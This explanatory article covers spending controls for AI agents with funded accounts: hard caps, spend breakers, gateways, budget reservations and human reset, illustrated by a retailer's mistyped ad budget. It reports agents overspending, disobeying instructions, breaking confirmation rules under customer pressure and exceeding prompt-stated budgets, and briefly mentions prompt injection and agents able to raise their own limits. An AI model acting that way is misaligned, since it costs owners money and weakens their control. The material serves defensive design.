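# Spend circuit breakers and human reset for AI agents that can commit money

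## Agents that spend from a funded account, and where a person can step in

A spend circuit breaker, or spend breaker for short, is an automatic control that halts an AI agent's spending when a measured quantity, such as dollars per hour, crosses a threshold. It is named after the electrical switch that cuts off excess current and stays off until someone resets it. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by operating other software. Many agents only look things up or write text. Some can also launch advertising campaigns, make payments, place trades or rent computers, so their mistakes cost money.

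An agent needs two things before it can spend. It needs a funded account, meaning an account from which an instruction can commit money at once: an advertising account with a card on file, a wallet, a brokerage account, a cloud account that bills by use. And it needs write access, which is permission to change things in the account as opposed to reading its data. An agent with read access can report that a campaign is doing badly. With write access it can double the campaign's budget. The owner can often choose between the two. Levitan and Patel (2026), in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, describe rules that let an agent read performance data while barring it from changing budgets or campaigns. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside software.)

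In advertising, Meta opened its ad accounts to outside agents in April 2026. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) noted that these agents could create and edit campaigns from the first day, whereas Google and Amazon had begun with mainly read-only connections. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers a wallet that an agent operates itself, holding funds and paying for services within limits that the owner sets. In trading, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can read all of a customer's accounts but place trades in only one, and it can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July 2026, according to The Information. In metered computing, InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that an operator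 gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and asked it to scan a hobbyist network called DN42. The agent rented five large servers for the job, and a day later the operator's card was charged $6,531.30.

### Committing money and paying it

A commitment is an action that obliges the account to pay, either immediately or later, and the delay can be long. Google, for example, offers advertisers three payment arrangements. With postpay, it charges the card after the ads have run. With monthly invoicing, it extends credit and sends a bill. With prepay, the advertiser pays first and the ads stop when the money runs out. Google says it charges postpay customers when their balance reaches a set threshold and again on the first of the month. Between charges, the card statement doesn't show what an agent has committed, so a breaker that monitored the card would miss those commitments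 until Google charged for them.

Wallets have a version of the same gap. On a blockchain, an owner can approve another party to draw up to a certain sum later. Circle cautiously counts the whole sum against the wallet's limit as soon as the agent submits the approval, even though no money has moved yet. But Circle's limits cover only requests that pass through Circle, and they do not cancel approvals already given. Someone holding an old approval can therefore still draw on it after the agent has been halted.

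Some commitments are easier to undo than others. Pausing an advertising campaign saves the unspent budget but doesn't recover money spent on ads people have already seen. A customer can sell shares that an agent bought by mistake, but only at the market price at the time of sale. Used computing time can't be recovered, and funds from a completed wallet transfer generally come back only if the recipient returns them.

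Refunds are at the seller's discretion, so anyone designing controls should assume that money spent by mistake won't be recovered. AWS cut the DN42 operator's bill to $1,894 after negotiation. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) reports getting nothing back from OpenAI after an agent ran up almost $500. "There's no refund button," an executive named Jenkins told Fortune (2026) after his AI use cost him $1,000 in a weekend. Even proof that the agent disobeyed may not get the buyer a refund. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, and the retailer can show that the order came through the shopper's account.

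### One action from proposal to reset

An agent's spending action passes through up to eight stages. The table follows an advertising campaign through them.

| Stage | What happens to the campaign | Control that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent works out a campaign and a budget | None |
| Approved | A person allows or refuses it | Pre-launch approval |
| Created | The campaign exists in the account but is inactive | Paused-by-default creation |
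| Activated | A further command switches it on | Hard cap |
| Spending | The platform shows ads and the account owes for them | Hard cap |
| Reported | The spending appears in the account's data | Spend breaker (measuring) |
| Halted | The breaker trips and spending stops | Spend breaker (stopping) |
| Reset | A person lets spending resume | Human reset |

Most actions never reach the last two stages, and many skip some of the earlier ones. A wallet payment, for instance, usually has no inactive state, so the money leaves the account once the agent submits it. A breaker may also count spending before the platform reports it.

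**Pre-launch approval** is a person's decision to allow or refuse a specific action before it takes effect. Robinhood (2026) offers it on a credit card for agents, where the customer can choose to approve every purchase by hand. Approving everything is tiresome, so designers look for a rule about when to ask. A rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent consult a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. The same text lists purchases among the irreversible actions, so the rule, read literally, sends every purchase to a person, however cheap, and the spending limit matters only for commitments that the owner can reverse.

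**Paused-by-default creation** means that new campaigns, orders or payments start inactive and spend nothing until they are activated in a separate step. Meta's command-line tool for advertisers works this way. A person can review the paused campaign and approve it by activating it, but the tool doesn't require this, so someone has to arrange for the review. *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) ends its sample commands with three that set the campaign, the ad set (a group of ads with shared targeting) and the ad to active. An agent that can create a campaign with the tool can also run these commands. It can also skip the pause, since Meta's *Command Reference* lists "active" as a permitted status at creation.

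**A hard cap** is a limit that blocks any commitment that would exceed it, without halting anything else. Examples are Circle's transfer limits and the lifetime spending limit that an advertiser can put on a Meta campaign. A daily advertising budget is looser. According to Meta's *Budgets*, the figure is an average, and the platform may spend up to 25% more on a good day. Going without caps can be expensive. Fortune relays a report that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in a single month after rolling out access without them, though that presumably reflects many users and not one runaway agent.

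**The spend breaker** halts all spending once it trips, whereas a hard cap blocks only payments that would exceed the limit. Suppose a wallet has a limit of $100 a day and the agent has already paid out $90. A hard cap blocks a payment of $20 but allows one of $5, while a tripped breaker blocks both. The argument for this blunt response is that spending far outside the plan suggests something is wrong with the agent, so its small payments deserve no more trust than its large ones. However, a breaker occasionally halts legitimate spending, and the owner then loses whatever business that spending would have brought in.

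A breaker also can't respond to spending until that spending appears in the data it reads. The time this takes is the reporting delay. InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. Overshoot is the money that flows out after spending crosses the threshold and before it actually stops, and a long reporting delay makes the overshoot large.

The **human reset** is a deliberate act by an authorised person that lets spending resume after the breaker trips. It is needed because the breaker is latched, meaning it keeps spending halted even if the measured quantity falls back below the threshold. Without the latch, a breaker on hourly spending would let a faulty agent start spending again as soon as the hour ended.

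People can also halt an agent themselves. Robinhood, for example, lets customers disconnect theirs with one tap. That works if the customer is watching, but Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies can "move quickly, and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time." Hard caps and breakers work with nobody present, while approval and reset need a person. Activation needs a person only if the owner has withheld that step from the agent.

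### Why an agent raises the stakes

Employees mistype budgets too, and businesses survive it. Four things make the same carelessness worse in an agent.

One difference between an agent and a human clerk is speed. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a financial company used to reconcile its ledger. The agent met a corrupted value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and it kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, at a cost of about $50,000. The story is third-hand, since Churchill took it from a news report on a Google Cloud and Mandiant study, and it implies a high price of roughly $3 a call. But even a loss well below $50,000 would be more than a clerk could waste in an hour by clicking.

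Agents also run unattended. Albergotti was travelling in Europe for two weeks while an agent on his computer at home reviewed the same data over and over. OpenAI charged him $5 each time his credit ran out, on some days more than 20 times, and he had never set a limit on these top-ups. A cap on the size of a single payment would not have stopped such small charges; only a limit on the running total would have. Meta's tool has an option that suppresses all interactive prompts so that users can run it unattended.

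Retries can also multiply spending. The DN42 agent applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole installation each time, for a job that members of the network thought a $5-a-month server could handle. A person who repeated a step and got a second bank of servers would probably notice. According to research by the security company Forcepoint, reported in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, one simple request can set off tens or hundreds of paid operations with no attacker involved. Forcepoint sells security products and so has an interest in raising this concern, but the DN42 bill fits the description.

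The last difference, which has no good parallel among employees, is that a language model may follow an instruction it finds in a web page, email or message as if it came from the owner. Researchers call this prompt injection, and *I-HITL* (2026) treats it as a tested risk for agents that manage a wallet. Outsiders can also do harm through ordinary conversation. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) describes people on the network misleading the agent and wasting its paid AWS traffic. These risks are a strong reason not to give an agent full control of an account. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) makes this point about wallets, where whoever holds the private key can ordinarily do anything, and recommends delegated authority with spending caps, time limits, emergency revocation and thresholds for human approval.

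### A retailer with 20 campaigns

A constructed case will help to compare the controls. A retailer runs 20 advertising campaigns at $50 a day each, so its plan is to spend $1,000 a day. An agent manages the campaigns through a tool that takes budgets in cents. The right entry for $50 is therefore 5,000. The agent makes the conversion, then treats the result as a dollar figure and converts again:

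$50 × 100 = 5,000 cents (correct)

5,000 × 100 = 500,000 cents = $5,000 a day

One campaign now has a daily budget of $5,000, a hundred times the intended $50. The other 19 have $50 each, so the account's daily budget totals $5,950.

This slip is easy to make. In the sample published by Holstein and colleagues, a comment gives a campaign's budget as "50.00" and the command beneath it sets the daily budget to 5000. Meta states elsewhere that the unit is cents, but Zernio, a third-party service that also creates Meta campaigns, has a sample request with a budget of 50, apparently in whole dollars. Suppose the retailer's developers have written a small program that accepts dollars and multiplies by 100 before passing the figure to Meta. If an agent that has read Meta's instructions enters 5000 for a $50 budget, the program will set a budget of $5,000, even though each part is working as designed.

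The result is also valid. A larger advertiser might well spend $5,000 a day on one campaign, so Meta cannot tell from the number alone that this retailer did not mean to.

If the agent sets the wrong budget when creating a campaign, the campaign stays paused until activation, and someone may spot the mistake before then. If it makes the mistake when changing the budget of one of the 20 campaigns already running, the $5,000 daily budget applies without a paused stage, and the retailer's loss depends on how soon something or someone stops the campaign.

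## What a spend breaker measures and where it is enforced

A spend breaker compares a number with a threshold, so it responds only to mistakes that change that number. The retailer's $5,000 budget would change almost any number the breaker might measure. Many mistakes are harder to detect, and a breaker that stops one of them immediately may never trip on another.

### Six quantities a breaker can measure

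The size of a single commitment is the fastest thing to check, because the amount appears in the agent's instruction before any money moves. A breaker that trips on any campaign budget above $200 a day would halt the retailer's agent before the $5,000 budget took effect. For an open-ended commitment, the designer has to decide over what period to count the spending. A campaign at $50 a day with no end date commits $50 by tomorrow and $1,500 over 30 days.

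A size limit doesn't stop repeated small charges, such as Albergotti's $5 charges, because it treats each repeat like the first payment. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of whether models can be trusted with purchases, recorded 141 scam events, of which 112 were repeat charges or prices above the listed one. Asked to pay again for data they had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The benchmark recommends checking receipts and listed prices before paying, which would catch duplicates too small to affect any spending total.

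Measuring cumulative spend over a window, such as dollars per day, catches repeated small charges if they add up to enough to trip the breaker. With a limit of $1,000 per calendar day, however, an agent can spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A rolling window covering the last 24 hours prevents this. A cumulative limit is also slow, because the total has to build up before the breaker trips.

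The rate of spend gives an earlier warning. Suppose the retailer's ads spend evenly around the clock. The plan of $1,000 a day comes to about $42 an hour, and the mistaken budget raises this to about $248. A breaker set at $1,500 a day would trip after six hours. One set at $125 in any hour would trip after about 30 minutes, if the spending data arrived without delay. But a fault that cost $100 an hour would never trip the hourly breaker, and it would waste $2,400 a day. A busy sale might trip it even when nothing was wrong.

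The number of actions is easy to count and says little about money. Suppose the retailer limits the agent to 10 requests a minute:

- One request raises a campaign's budget to $5,000 a day. It passes.
- Ten requests in a minute create ten campaigns at $50 a day each. They pass, and an agent that keeps this up for an hour has committed the retailer to $30,000 a day.
- Eleven requests in a minute read performance reports and commit nothing. The limit blocks the eleventh.

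Such limits still help against loops. Limited to 10 requests a minute, Churchill's ledger agent would have made 600 calls in an hour and spent about $2,000 instead of $50,000. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up a victim's AI bill, caps an agent's total calls at 10, 15 or 30, depending on how strict the owner wants to be. It also adds a separate breaker on cumulative cost.

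Trading needs another measure, because an agent that buys $1,000 of shares hasn't lost $1,000. One such measure is loss from a peak, the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. If the account reaches $10,000 and drops to $9,000, the loss from the peak is 10%. This measure catches a run of bad trades even if each is small and within budget. But a 10% breaker would also trip if the account started at $10,000, rose to $15,000 and slipped to $13,500, although the customer was still $3,500 ahead. A withdrawal also counts as a loss unless the software adjusts for it. The measure has no obvious use in advertising, where money spent leaves the account for good.

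Cost per result is spending divided by what it bought, such as sales. If the retailer's $1,000 a day normally brings 50 sales, each costs $20. If the checkout page breaks, spending stays on plan but sales stop, and cost per result is the only one of the six measures that would reveal it. Staying within budget is a poor guide to spending well. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra passed 79 of 80 payment tasks with no payment or budget errors, yet on research questions the scoring rule attributed $65.50 of every $100 it spent to credit its answers failed to earn. Cost per result is hard to use because sales can come days after the ad, and the ratio fluctuates widely when sales are few. With no sales it is undefined, so a breaker needs a minimum amount of spending before it applies the test.

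For the retailer, a size limit and a rolling daily total would cover most of the failures described so far. A limit on the hourly rate mainly reduces the loss before the breaker trips, and cost per result is probably better suited to a slower check.

### Five places to enforce a limit

An enforcement point is where the system checks a limit and can stop an action. The table lists these points from the easiest for an agent to bypass to the hardest.

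| Enforcement point | Who can change the limit | What happens if the agent ignores its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Whoever writes the prompt; text the agent reads later may override it | It keeps spending |
| The agent's own program | The developers, and the agent too if it can edit its own files | The program blocks the action, unless the agent reaches the account another way |
| A gateway between agent and account | The gateway's administrator | The gateway blocks the action, provided the agent has no login of its own |
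| The platform | Anyone with permission to edit the limit, possibly including the agent | The platform applies the limit, whichever route the agent used |
| The payment provider | The holder of the card or wallet | The provider declines the payment, but the account may still owe for what it used |

A limit stated in the prompt doesn't stop an agent from exceeding it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits on agents that repair faulty programs. The budgets were set in tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers bill for language models. When the prompt stated a budget of 1,532 tokens and nothing enforced it, the agents used 9,281 on average, about six times the budget. With no budget in the prompt, they used 10,088. When software enforced the limit without the agents' knowledge, average use fell to 630.

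The main experiment used a single open model, and stronger models might respect a stated budget better. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It tested five frontier agents and found them consistently over-optimistic, spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed when they should have alerted the user. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, enforcing the limit also reduced the share of programs repaired from 73.5% to 53.5%, because it stopped some agents that would have finished.

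Agents are also more likely to break prompt rules under pressure. In *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), the prompt required an explicit "yes" before any booking change, but simulated airline customers refused to confirm and told the agent to get on with it. Agents broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with the older GPT-4.1. Haiku never broke it with cooperative customers. There were no violations when software withheld the booking tools until the customer said yes, but this was guaranteed because the software and the scoring used the same test for a "yes".

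Withholding tools in this way enforces the limit in the agent's own program. It works whether or not the model cooperates, but it covers only actions that go through the program. If the agent can also run commands on the computer and find the account's password there, it can bypass the limit. A developer can also bypass it by accident, by connecting a new tool and forgetting to include it in the count.

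A gateway is separate software that receives the agent's requests and passes on the ones it allows. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for language models. Each rule specifies a group of users, a model or group of models, a time window and a dollar threshold. One sample rule emails the user at 90% of a monthly allowance, then blocks further use and sends a second email at 100%. New rules are on by default, because nobody notices when someone has forgotten to switch on a cap. An advertiser could put the same kind of gateway in front of its ad account. The gateway should then hold the only login that can change campaigns.

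Limits set on the platform apply to every route into the account, including a login the owner has forgotten about. However, they may be ordinary settings that an agent can change. An agent with permission to edit a Meta campaign can presumably also raise the campaign's lifetime spending limit, unless the owner has withheld permission to change it.

A spending limit enforced by the payment provider is the hardest for an agent to get around, since the agent usually has no access to the card's or wallet's settings. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of ATXP, a payment provider that rejects an agent's request once its wallet is empty. Enforcement by the payment provider works better with prepaid funds than under Google's postpay arrangement, where the advertiser still owes for the ads if the bank declines the charge. An owner therefore has reason to combine a gateway, which can act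 before the agent commits money, with a limited prepaid balance in case the gateway fails.

### Counting afterwards and reserving beforehand

A limit can fail even at a good enforcement point if the software counts spending too late. Suppose an account has a limit of $1,000 and an agent submits five $300 actions at the same moment. If the software adds up spending only after each action finishes, all five checks use a total of $0 and pass, and the agent spends $1,500.

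A reservation prevents this by setting aside the money before the action runs. *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling agents, states the rule as an inequality. It allows a new action only if

B + R + e ≤ L

where B is the spending already settled, R is the sum of active reservations, e is the estimated cost of the new action and L is the limit. In the example B stays at zero, because nothing has finished yet:

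| Action | Already reserved | Total with this action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $300 | Allowed |
| 2 | $300 | $600 | Allowed |
| 3 | $600 | $900 | Allowed |
| 4 | $900 | $1,200 | Refused |
| 5 | $900 | $1,200 | Refused |

The account spends $900. The check and the reservation have to happen as one indivisible step (an atomic operation). Otherwise actions 3 and 4 could both read $600 before either reserved anything, and both would pass. When an action finishes, the software replaces the estimate with the actual cost, so an action that reserved $300 and cost $280 releases $20.

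Khan tested this failure with agents that shared a budget. They exceeded it in all 30 trials when the software recorded spending after each call, but never with a properly locked counter. Khan found the same pattern outside experiments, in 11 of the incidents he collected from public bug reports.

A spend breaker can still let an agent exceed its limit if it doesn't count payments in progress. *APEX* (2026), a design for agent payments, computes daily spend only from payments that have settled or that the agent has already used. This keeps abandoned requests from using up the allowance, but several payments in progress at once could pass the same check unless another part of the system reserves the money.

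Reservations tie up budget that the agent may not need. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost, because the price of a language model call depends on how much the model writes. If the software in the example had reserved $600 for each $300 action, only one of the five would have passed. Advertising costs are more predictable because a campaign has a stated budget, but the reservation should still cover the most the platform may spend. With Meta's 25% leeway, a campaign with a $50 daily budget needs a reservation of $62.50 a day.

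The software also needs a rule for when an agent reserves money and then crashes. *Pollard* gives each reservation an expiry time, after which other actions can use the money. If the original action was only slow and still completes, the account can exceed its limit. *Agent libOS* (2026) is more cautious. It releases the reservation only if the action certainly never started, and charges the full reserved amount if the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement. For payments, the cautious rule seems better because wrongly held budget is easier to recover than money that has been paid out.

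### Agent Contracts and splitting a budget

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. To prevent this, it proposes a contract, fixed before the agent starts, that sets a time limit, a test of success, and budgets for resources such as tokens, calls, web searches and dollars. The contract ends as soon as any one budget runs out. The agent's prompt includes the remaining budgets, and a separate monitor adds up usage after each action and halts the agent if it exceeds a budget.

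Ye and Tan admit that the monitor can't stop an expensive call midway, because the provider gives the total usage only after the call ends. The monitor can only block the next call. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan offer this as evidence that enforcement works, although the agent was 40% over budget by then. An advertising campaign is easier to control in this respect, since its budget is known at the start and someone can pause it while it runs.

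The paper's main experiment tested agents on 70 programming problems, with and without contracts. With contracts, average usage fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%, but that difference could be due to chance. Much of the saving probably came from the contract's limit of three rounds of revision, compared with six for the other agents. The contract also reminded the agent of its limits and set a budget of 50,000 tokens, but a typical run used far fewer tokens than the budget allowed. This is some evidence for counting actions when the danger is a loop.

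When an agent delegates work to helper agents, each helper needs a share of the budget. *Concordat*, the software library behind the airline experiment, subtracts each helper's allowance from the parent's budget. A parent with $1,000 that gives $300 to each of three helpers has $100 left and cannot fund a fourth at $300. The arithmetic is the same as for reservations. A parent with a limited dollar budget also can't create a helper with an unlimited one.

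Sikaroudi reports two defects in version 0.0.3, both fixed in 0.0.4. The library accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could hand over −$200 and end up with $300. The code that runs the agents also let them continue after their dollar budget reached zero. By design, the library still contains no model prices, so the developer's application has to report each dollar amount. If it doesn't, the dollar budget never goes down and never stops an agent.

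### A draft protocol for authorising single actions

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes a common format for deciding whether an agent may take a particular action at a particular moment. The document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This version, from September 2026, expires on 5 March 2027 and may be cited only as "work in progress," according to its cover text.

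The protocol separates the software that decides from the software that acts. To launch a campaign, the acting software sends the decision software the type of action, its details, its cost and a unique request number. The decision software then checks:

- whether someone has engaged the kill switch, which blocks all governed actions and takes precedence over every other rule;
- whether a policy exists for this type of action, since the default is to refuse;
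- whether the details fall within set bounds, such as a maximum budget;
- whether the cost fits every relevant budget, counting past spending and live reservations;
- whether a person has to approve the action.

If the action passes, the decision software reserves the money, records the decision and issues a permit. The acting software then launches the campaign and reports the outcome exactly once. A permit can have a deadline. If no report arrives by then, the permit becomes void and the money returns to the budget. Without a deadline, an agent could reserve the whole budget by requesting permits and never acting on them.

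Under the draft, an approval works once and can expire. The decision software checks the action again before it runs, so a kill switch engaged after the approval still blocks it. A repeated request with the same number gets the original answer and reserves nothing more. If the acting software can't tell whether an action went through, it must not try again. That rule would have barred the DN42 agent from repeating a setup whose result it hadn't checked, but it could still have requested new servers.

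Saha notes that these guarantees depend on there being no other way into the account. According to the abstract, irreversible actions never run autonomously, but the detailed rule applies only to actions in the "auto" tier. The "auto_capped" tier lets actions run automatically within a budget, and the draft doesn't require them to be reversible. An advertiser would probably put campaign launches in the capped tier, even though it can't recover money spent on ads.

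AADP is also not a spend breaker as it stands. When a budget runs out, the decision software blocks further actions that draw on it until the window ends, which makes the budget a hard cap. The kill switch halts everything, but no rule in the draft engages it at a spending threshold. An owner would have to add a program that monitors total spending and engages the switch. In the draft's basic two-role arrangement, that program would need the administrator's login, which can also approve actions and reload the spending policy. The owner should therefore create a third role that can only engage the switch.

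## Setting the thresholds

A breaker with a threshold of $1,500 doesn't limit the loss to $1,500. Money keeps flowing out while the platform reports the spending, the breaker checks the figures and the halt takes effect. The most that an account can lose is therefore:

threshold + rate of spend × (reporting delay + checking interval + time to stop) + commitments that cannot be cancelled

The threshold is the amount the breaker lets through before it trips. The rate of spend is how fast money leaves the account during the fault, and a cautious designer uses the highest rate the account allows. The checking interval is the time between two readings of the data. The whole interval counts because new figures may arrive just after a check. The time to stop is the time from the trip to the last dollar spent, because spending can continue while the platform receives the command and takes the ads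 down.

The last term covers obligations that the breaker hasn't counted and the owner can't undo. For example, if the agent has also ordered $800 of non-refundable product photographs, which don't appear in the ad platform's figures, the maximum rises by $800. But if the breaker counted the order when the agent placed it, the $800 is already in the total the breaker compares with the threshold, so the owner shouldn't add it again.

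The formula is of little use for a wallet with no hard cap, because an agent can send the whole balance in seconds and the owner can lose all of it. The formula also works only if the fault is large enough to reach the threshold. If the retailer's account spent $1,499 every day instead of the planned $1,000, a $1,500 daily breaker would never trip, and the retailer would overspend by nearly $15,000 in 30 days. The retailer needs a second limit, on the monthly total, to catch this.

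### Reporting delays and spending above the budget

Google Ads aims to report clicks, impressions and cost within an hour, though some systems may have temporary delays, according to Google's *About data freshness*. The official figure used to be higher. In *About Data Delay* (Zhang, 2025), a Google adviser said the delay was usually less than three hours. Two of Google's other advertising tools, Campaign Manager 360 and Display & Video 360, update click data every three to four hours, according to Google's *Report data freshness and availability*.

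According to its *Limits and Best Practices*, Meta refreshes its figures every 15 minutes, but they may keep changing for a couple of days after an ad ends. Meta also limits how often software can request the figures and rejects requests above the limit. A breaker must not treat an error message as zero spending.

Cloud billing is much slower. AWS updates the data in its budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass a threshold before the tool sends any notice. If the DN42 agent's $6,531 bill built up evenly over a day, a 12-hour gap would have let through about $3,270. A cloud breaker would do better to estimate spending by multiplying the number of servers an agent requests by their hourly price, which the owner knows in advance.

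Platforms may also spend more than the daily budget. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can spend up to twice their average daily budget in a day and 30.4 times that budget in a month. If the ads cost more than this, Google covers the difference. The retailer's mistaken $5,000 budget therefore permits $10,000 in one day and $152,000 in a month. An advertiser can instead set a total budget for a campaign of 3 to 90 days. Google won't exceed that total, but there is no daily limit, according to its *How budget changes take effect*. For ChatGPT ads, OpenAI allows up to twice the daily budget in a day and seven times that budget over seven days.

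Meta's *Budget*, updated in March 2026, caps daily spending at 25% above the daily budget, but its *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, updated in October 2025, puts the cap at 75% above. With the sharing option, which lets ad sets lend each other up to 20% of their budgets, an ad set on $10 a day can spend $21. Planning for the higher cap is safer until Meta resolves the discrepancy. A campaign with a $50 daily budget then needs a reservation of $87.50 a day, or $105 with sharing, because the $62.50 allowed by the lower cap may be too little.

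### The retailer's loss

To estimate the retailer's loss, suppose the $5,000 budget takes effect at midnight and spending is spread evenly across the day. Suppose also that the platform reports spending three hours late, the breaker checks once an hour, stopping takes five minutes, and the retailer can cancel all its commitments. The account spends about $248 an hour instead of the planned $42.

With a threshold of $1,500 per calendar day, the calculation is:

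Time to cross the threshold: $1,500 ÷ $247.92 = 6.05 hours

Time until spending stops: 6.05 + 3 + 1 + 0.08 = 10.13 hours

Total spent: $1,500 + $247.92 × 4.083 = $2,512

The plan allowed $422 for those ten hours, so the retailer has overspent by $2,090. The table compares this with other controls. The table's hourly breaker checks only completed clock hours, so it can't trip until the first hour ends.

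| Control | Spending stops after | Total spent | Above plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, for one day | – | $5,950 | $4,950 |
| Breaker at $1,500 in a day | 10.1 hours | $2,512 | $2,090 |
| Breaker at $100 in any hour | 5.1 hours | $1,260 | $1,048 |
| Hard cap that refuses any doubling of a budget | The change never takes effect | As planned | $0 |

The hard cap is the best option because it checks the agent's instruction and doesn't need spending data. It should also rarely block sensible changes. Meta's *Budget* advises advertisers to raise budgets by no more than 20% a day, and at that pace a budget takes four days to double. However, an agent could get around the cap with eight raises of 90% each, which would take a $50 budget past $5,000. Comparing the new budget with last week's would prevent this. New campaigns have no earlier budget, so they need a cap in dollars.

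Of the $2,512, the three-hour reporting delay accounts for $744, the hourly check for $248 and the time to stop for only $21, so a faster stop would save little. If the reporting delay were one hour, Google's current objective, the total would fall to $2,016. If Google used its full allowance and spent at twice the budgeted rate, the total would be $3,525 with the original threshold and delays.

An owner can also work backwards from the largest loss they would accept. Suppose the retailer will let at most $2,000 go out before the account stops. Subtracting the $1,012 of overshoot leaves a threshold of $988, which is below the $1,000 plan and would halt the account on every normal day. Until the delays are shorter, no threshold can both keep the loss within $2,000 and allow normal spending. With a one-hour reporting delay and checks every 15 minutes, the overshoot falls to $331 and the threshold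 can be as high as $1,669.

### Fixed and rolling windows

With a fixed window, such as a calendar day, the spending total resets to zero at a set time. Google's monthly limit, for example, renews automatically on the first of the month, according to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*.

A rolling 24-hour window catches the retailer's mistake sooner. At midnight it already contains $1,000 of normal spending from the day before, and each faulty hour adds $248 while a normal $42 drops out. The total reaches $1,500 after 2.4 hours, and spending stops after 6.5 hours at $1,342 above plan, compared with $2,090 under a calendar-day window.

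Fixed windows have a worse problem when the data is late. If the mistake happens at 8 p.m., the account passes $1,500 for the day at about 10:40 p.m., but that figure doesn't appear until 1:40 a.m. the next day. A breaker that reads only the current day's total misses it and trips on the new day's spending instead. The ads stop at about 10:10 a.m., after the retailer has overspent by $2,915. If the owner prefers calendar days, the breaker should keep checking yesterday's total until the figures are complete. It should also start its day when the platform does. Meta, for example, reports in the ad account's time zone.

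### Warning, slowing and halting

A breaker can have lower thresholds that trigger a milder response than halting the account. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial for a gateway that controls access to AI models, sets an alert at $300 a month and a block at $400 for each engineer's access key. It advises setting the block at a figure "you're willing to interrupt someone over."

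An engineer who spends $400 evenly over a month has about a week between the alert and the block. The tutorial also limits each key to 500 requests a minute. If each request cost five cents, an agent running at that limit would spend the $100 between the alert and the block in four minutes. The alert is therefore mainly useful against slow overspending, and a sudden fault needs an automatic response.

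The breaker can restrict the agent before halting it. The retailer might set a warning at $1,200, a ban on new campaigns and budget increases at $1,350, and a full halt at $1,500. The ban lets existing campaigns continue, but it also leaves in force any wrong budget already set. At $248 an hour, spending would go from the warning to the halt in only 1.2 hours.

Lowering a budget that was set too high may not slow spending right away, because Google bases a campaign's limit for the day on the highest budget it had that day. If the agent sets $5,000 and someone changes it back to $50 a minute later, Google may still charge up to $10,000 that day. Spending will probably fall, because Google considers the new budget when it shows ads, but the owner can't count on the old limit until the next day.

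### Limits across accounts and agents

Total spending can grow too large even when every account stays within its own limit. If the retailer had five ad accounts, each with a $1,500 breaker, they could spend almost $7,500 a day without tripping any breaker. This is a realistic danger because agents that share a program also share its faults, so the dollars-and-cents mistake could hit every account on the same morning.

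A breaker on the combined total deals with this, and its threshold can be lower than the sum of the separate ones. Suppose each of five accounts spends $1,000 on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much spending varies) of $100. A threshold three standard deviations above average is $1,300 per account, which adds up to $6,500. If the accounts vary independently, high spending in one partly offsets low spending in another, so the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × $100 = $224. The combined threshold is then about $5,670. The advantage shrinks when a holiday raises spending in all five accounts at once. The total is also incomplete until the slowest platform reports, so a four-hour reporting delay on one platform can delay the combined breaker.

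Several people may set limits on the same agent, and they need a rule for when those limits conflict. *Persistent Billable State* proposes that the tightest limit applies, so a user could lower a company's allowance but not raise it.

### False trips

The retailer's 20 Google campaigns can spend $2,000 in a day even when every budget is correct, so a busy day could trip the $1,500 breaker. A threshold just above $2,000 would avoid this, but a real fault would then run for about two hours longer and add about $416 to the overspend.

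To compare possible thresholds, the owner can take the daily spending totals for the last 90 days, remove days with known faults and count how often each threshold would have tripped. One trip in 90 days means about four false trips a year. A threshold with no trips in that period could still cause about one false trip a month. When something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which for 90 days is 3.3% a day.

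A needless halt costs the business the profit it would have made. The retailer's $1,000 a day in advertising normally brings 50 sales. If each earns $30 before advertising costs, a ten-hour halt loses 21 sales worth $625 and saves $417 in advertising, a net loss of about $208. Lowering the threshold from $1,500 to $1,300 would stop a real fault 48 minutes earlier and save $166. The change therefore saves money only if it causes fewer than 0.8 extra needless halts for each real fault it catches. A business with rare faults would probably lose money by lowering the threshold.

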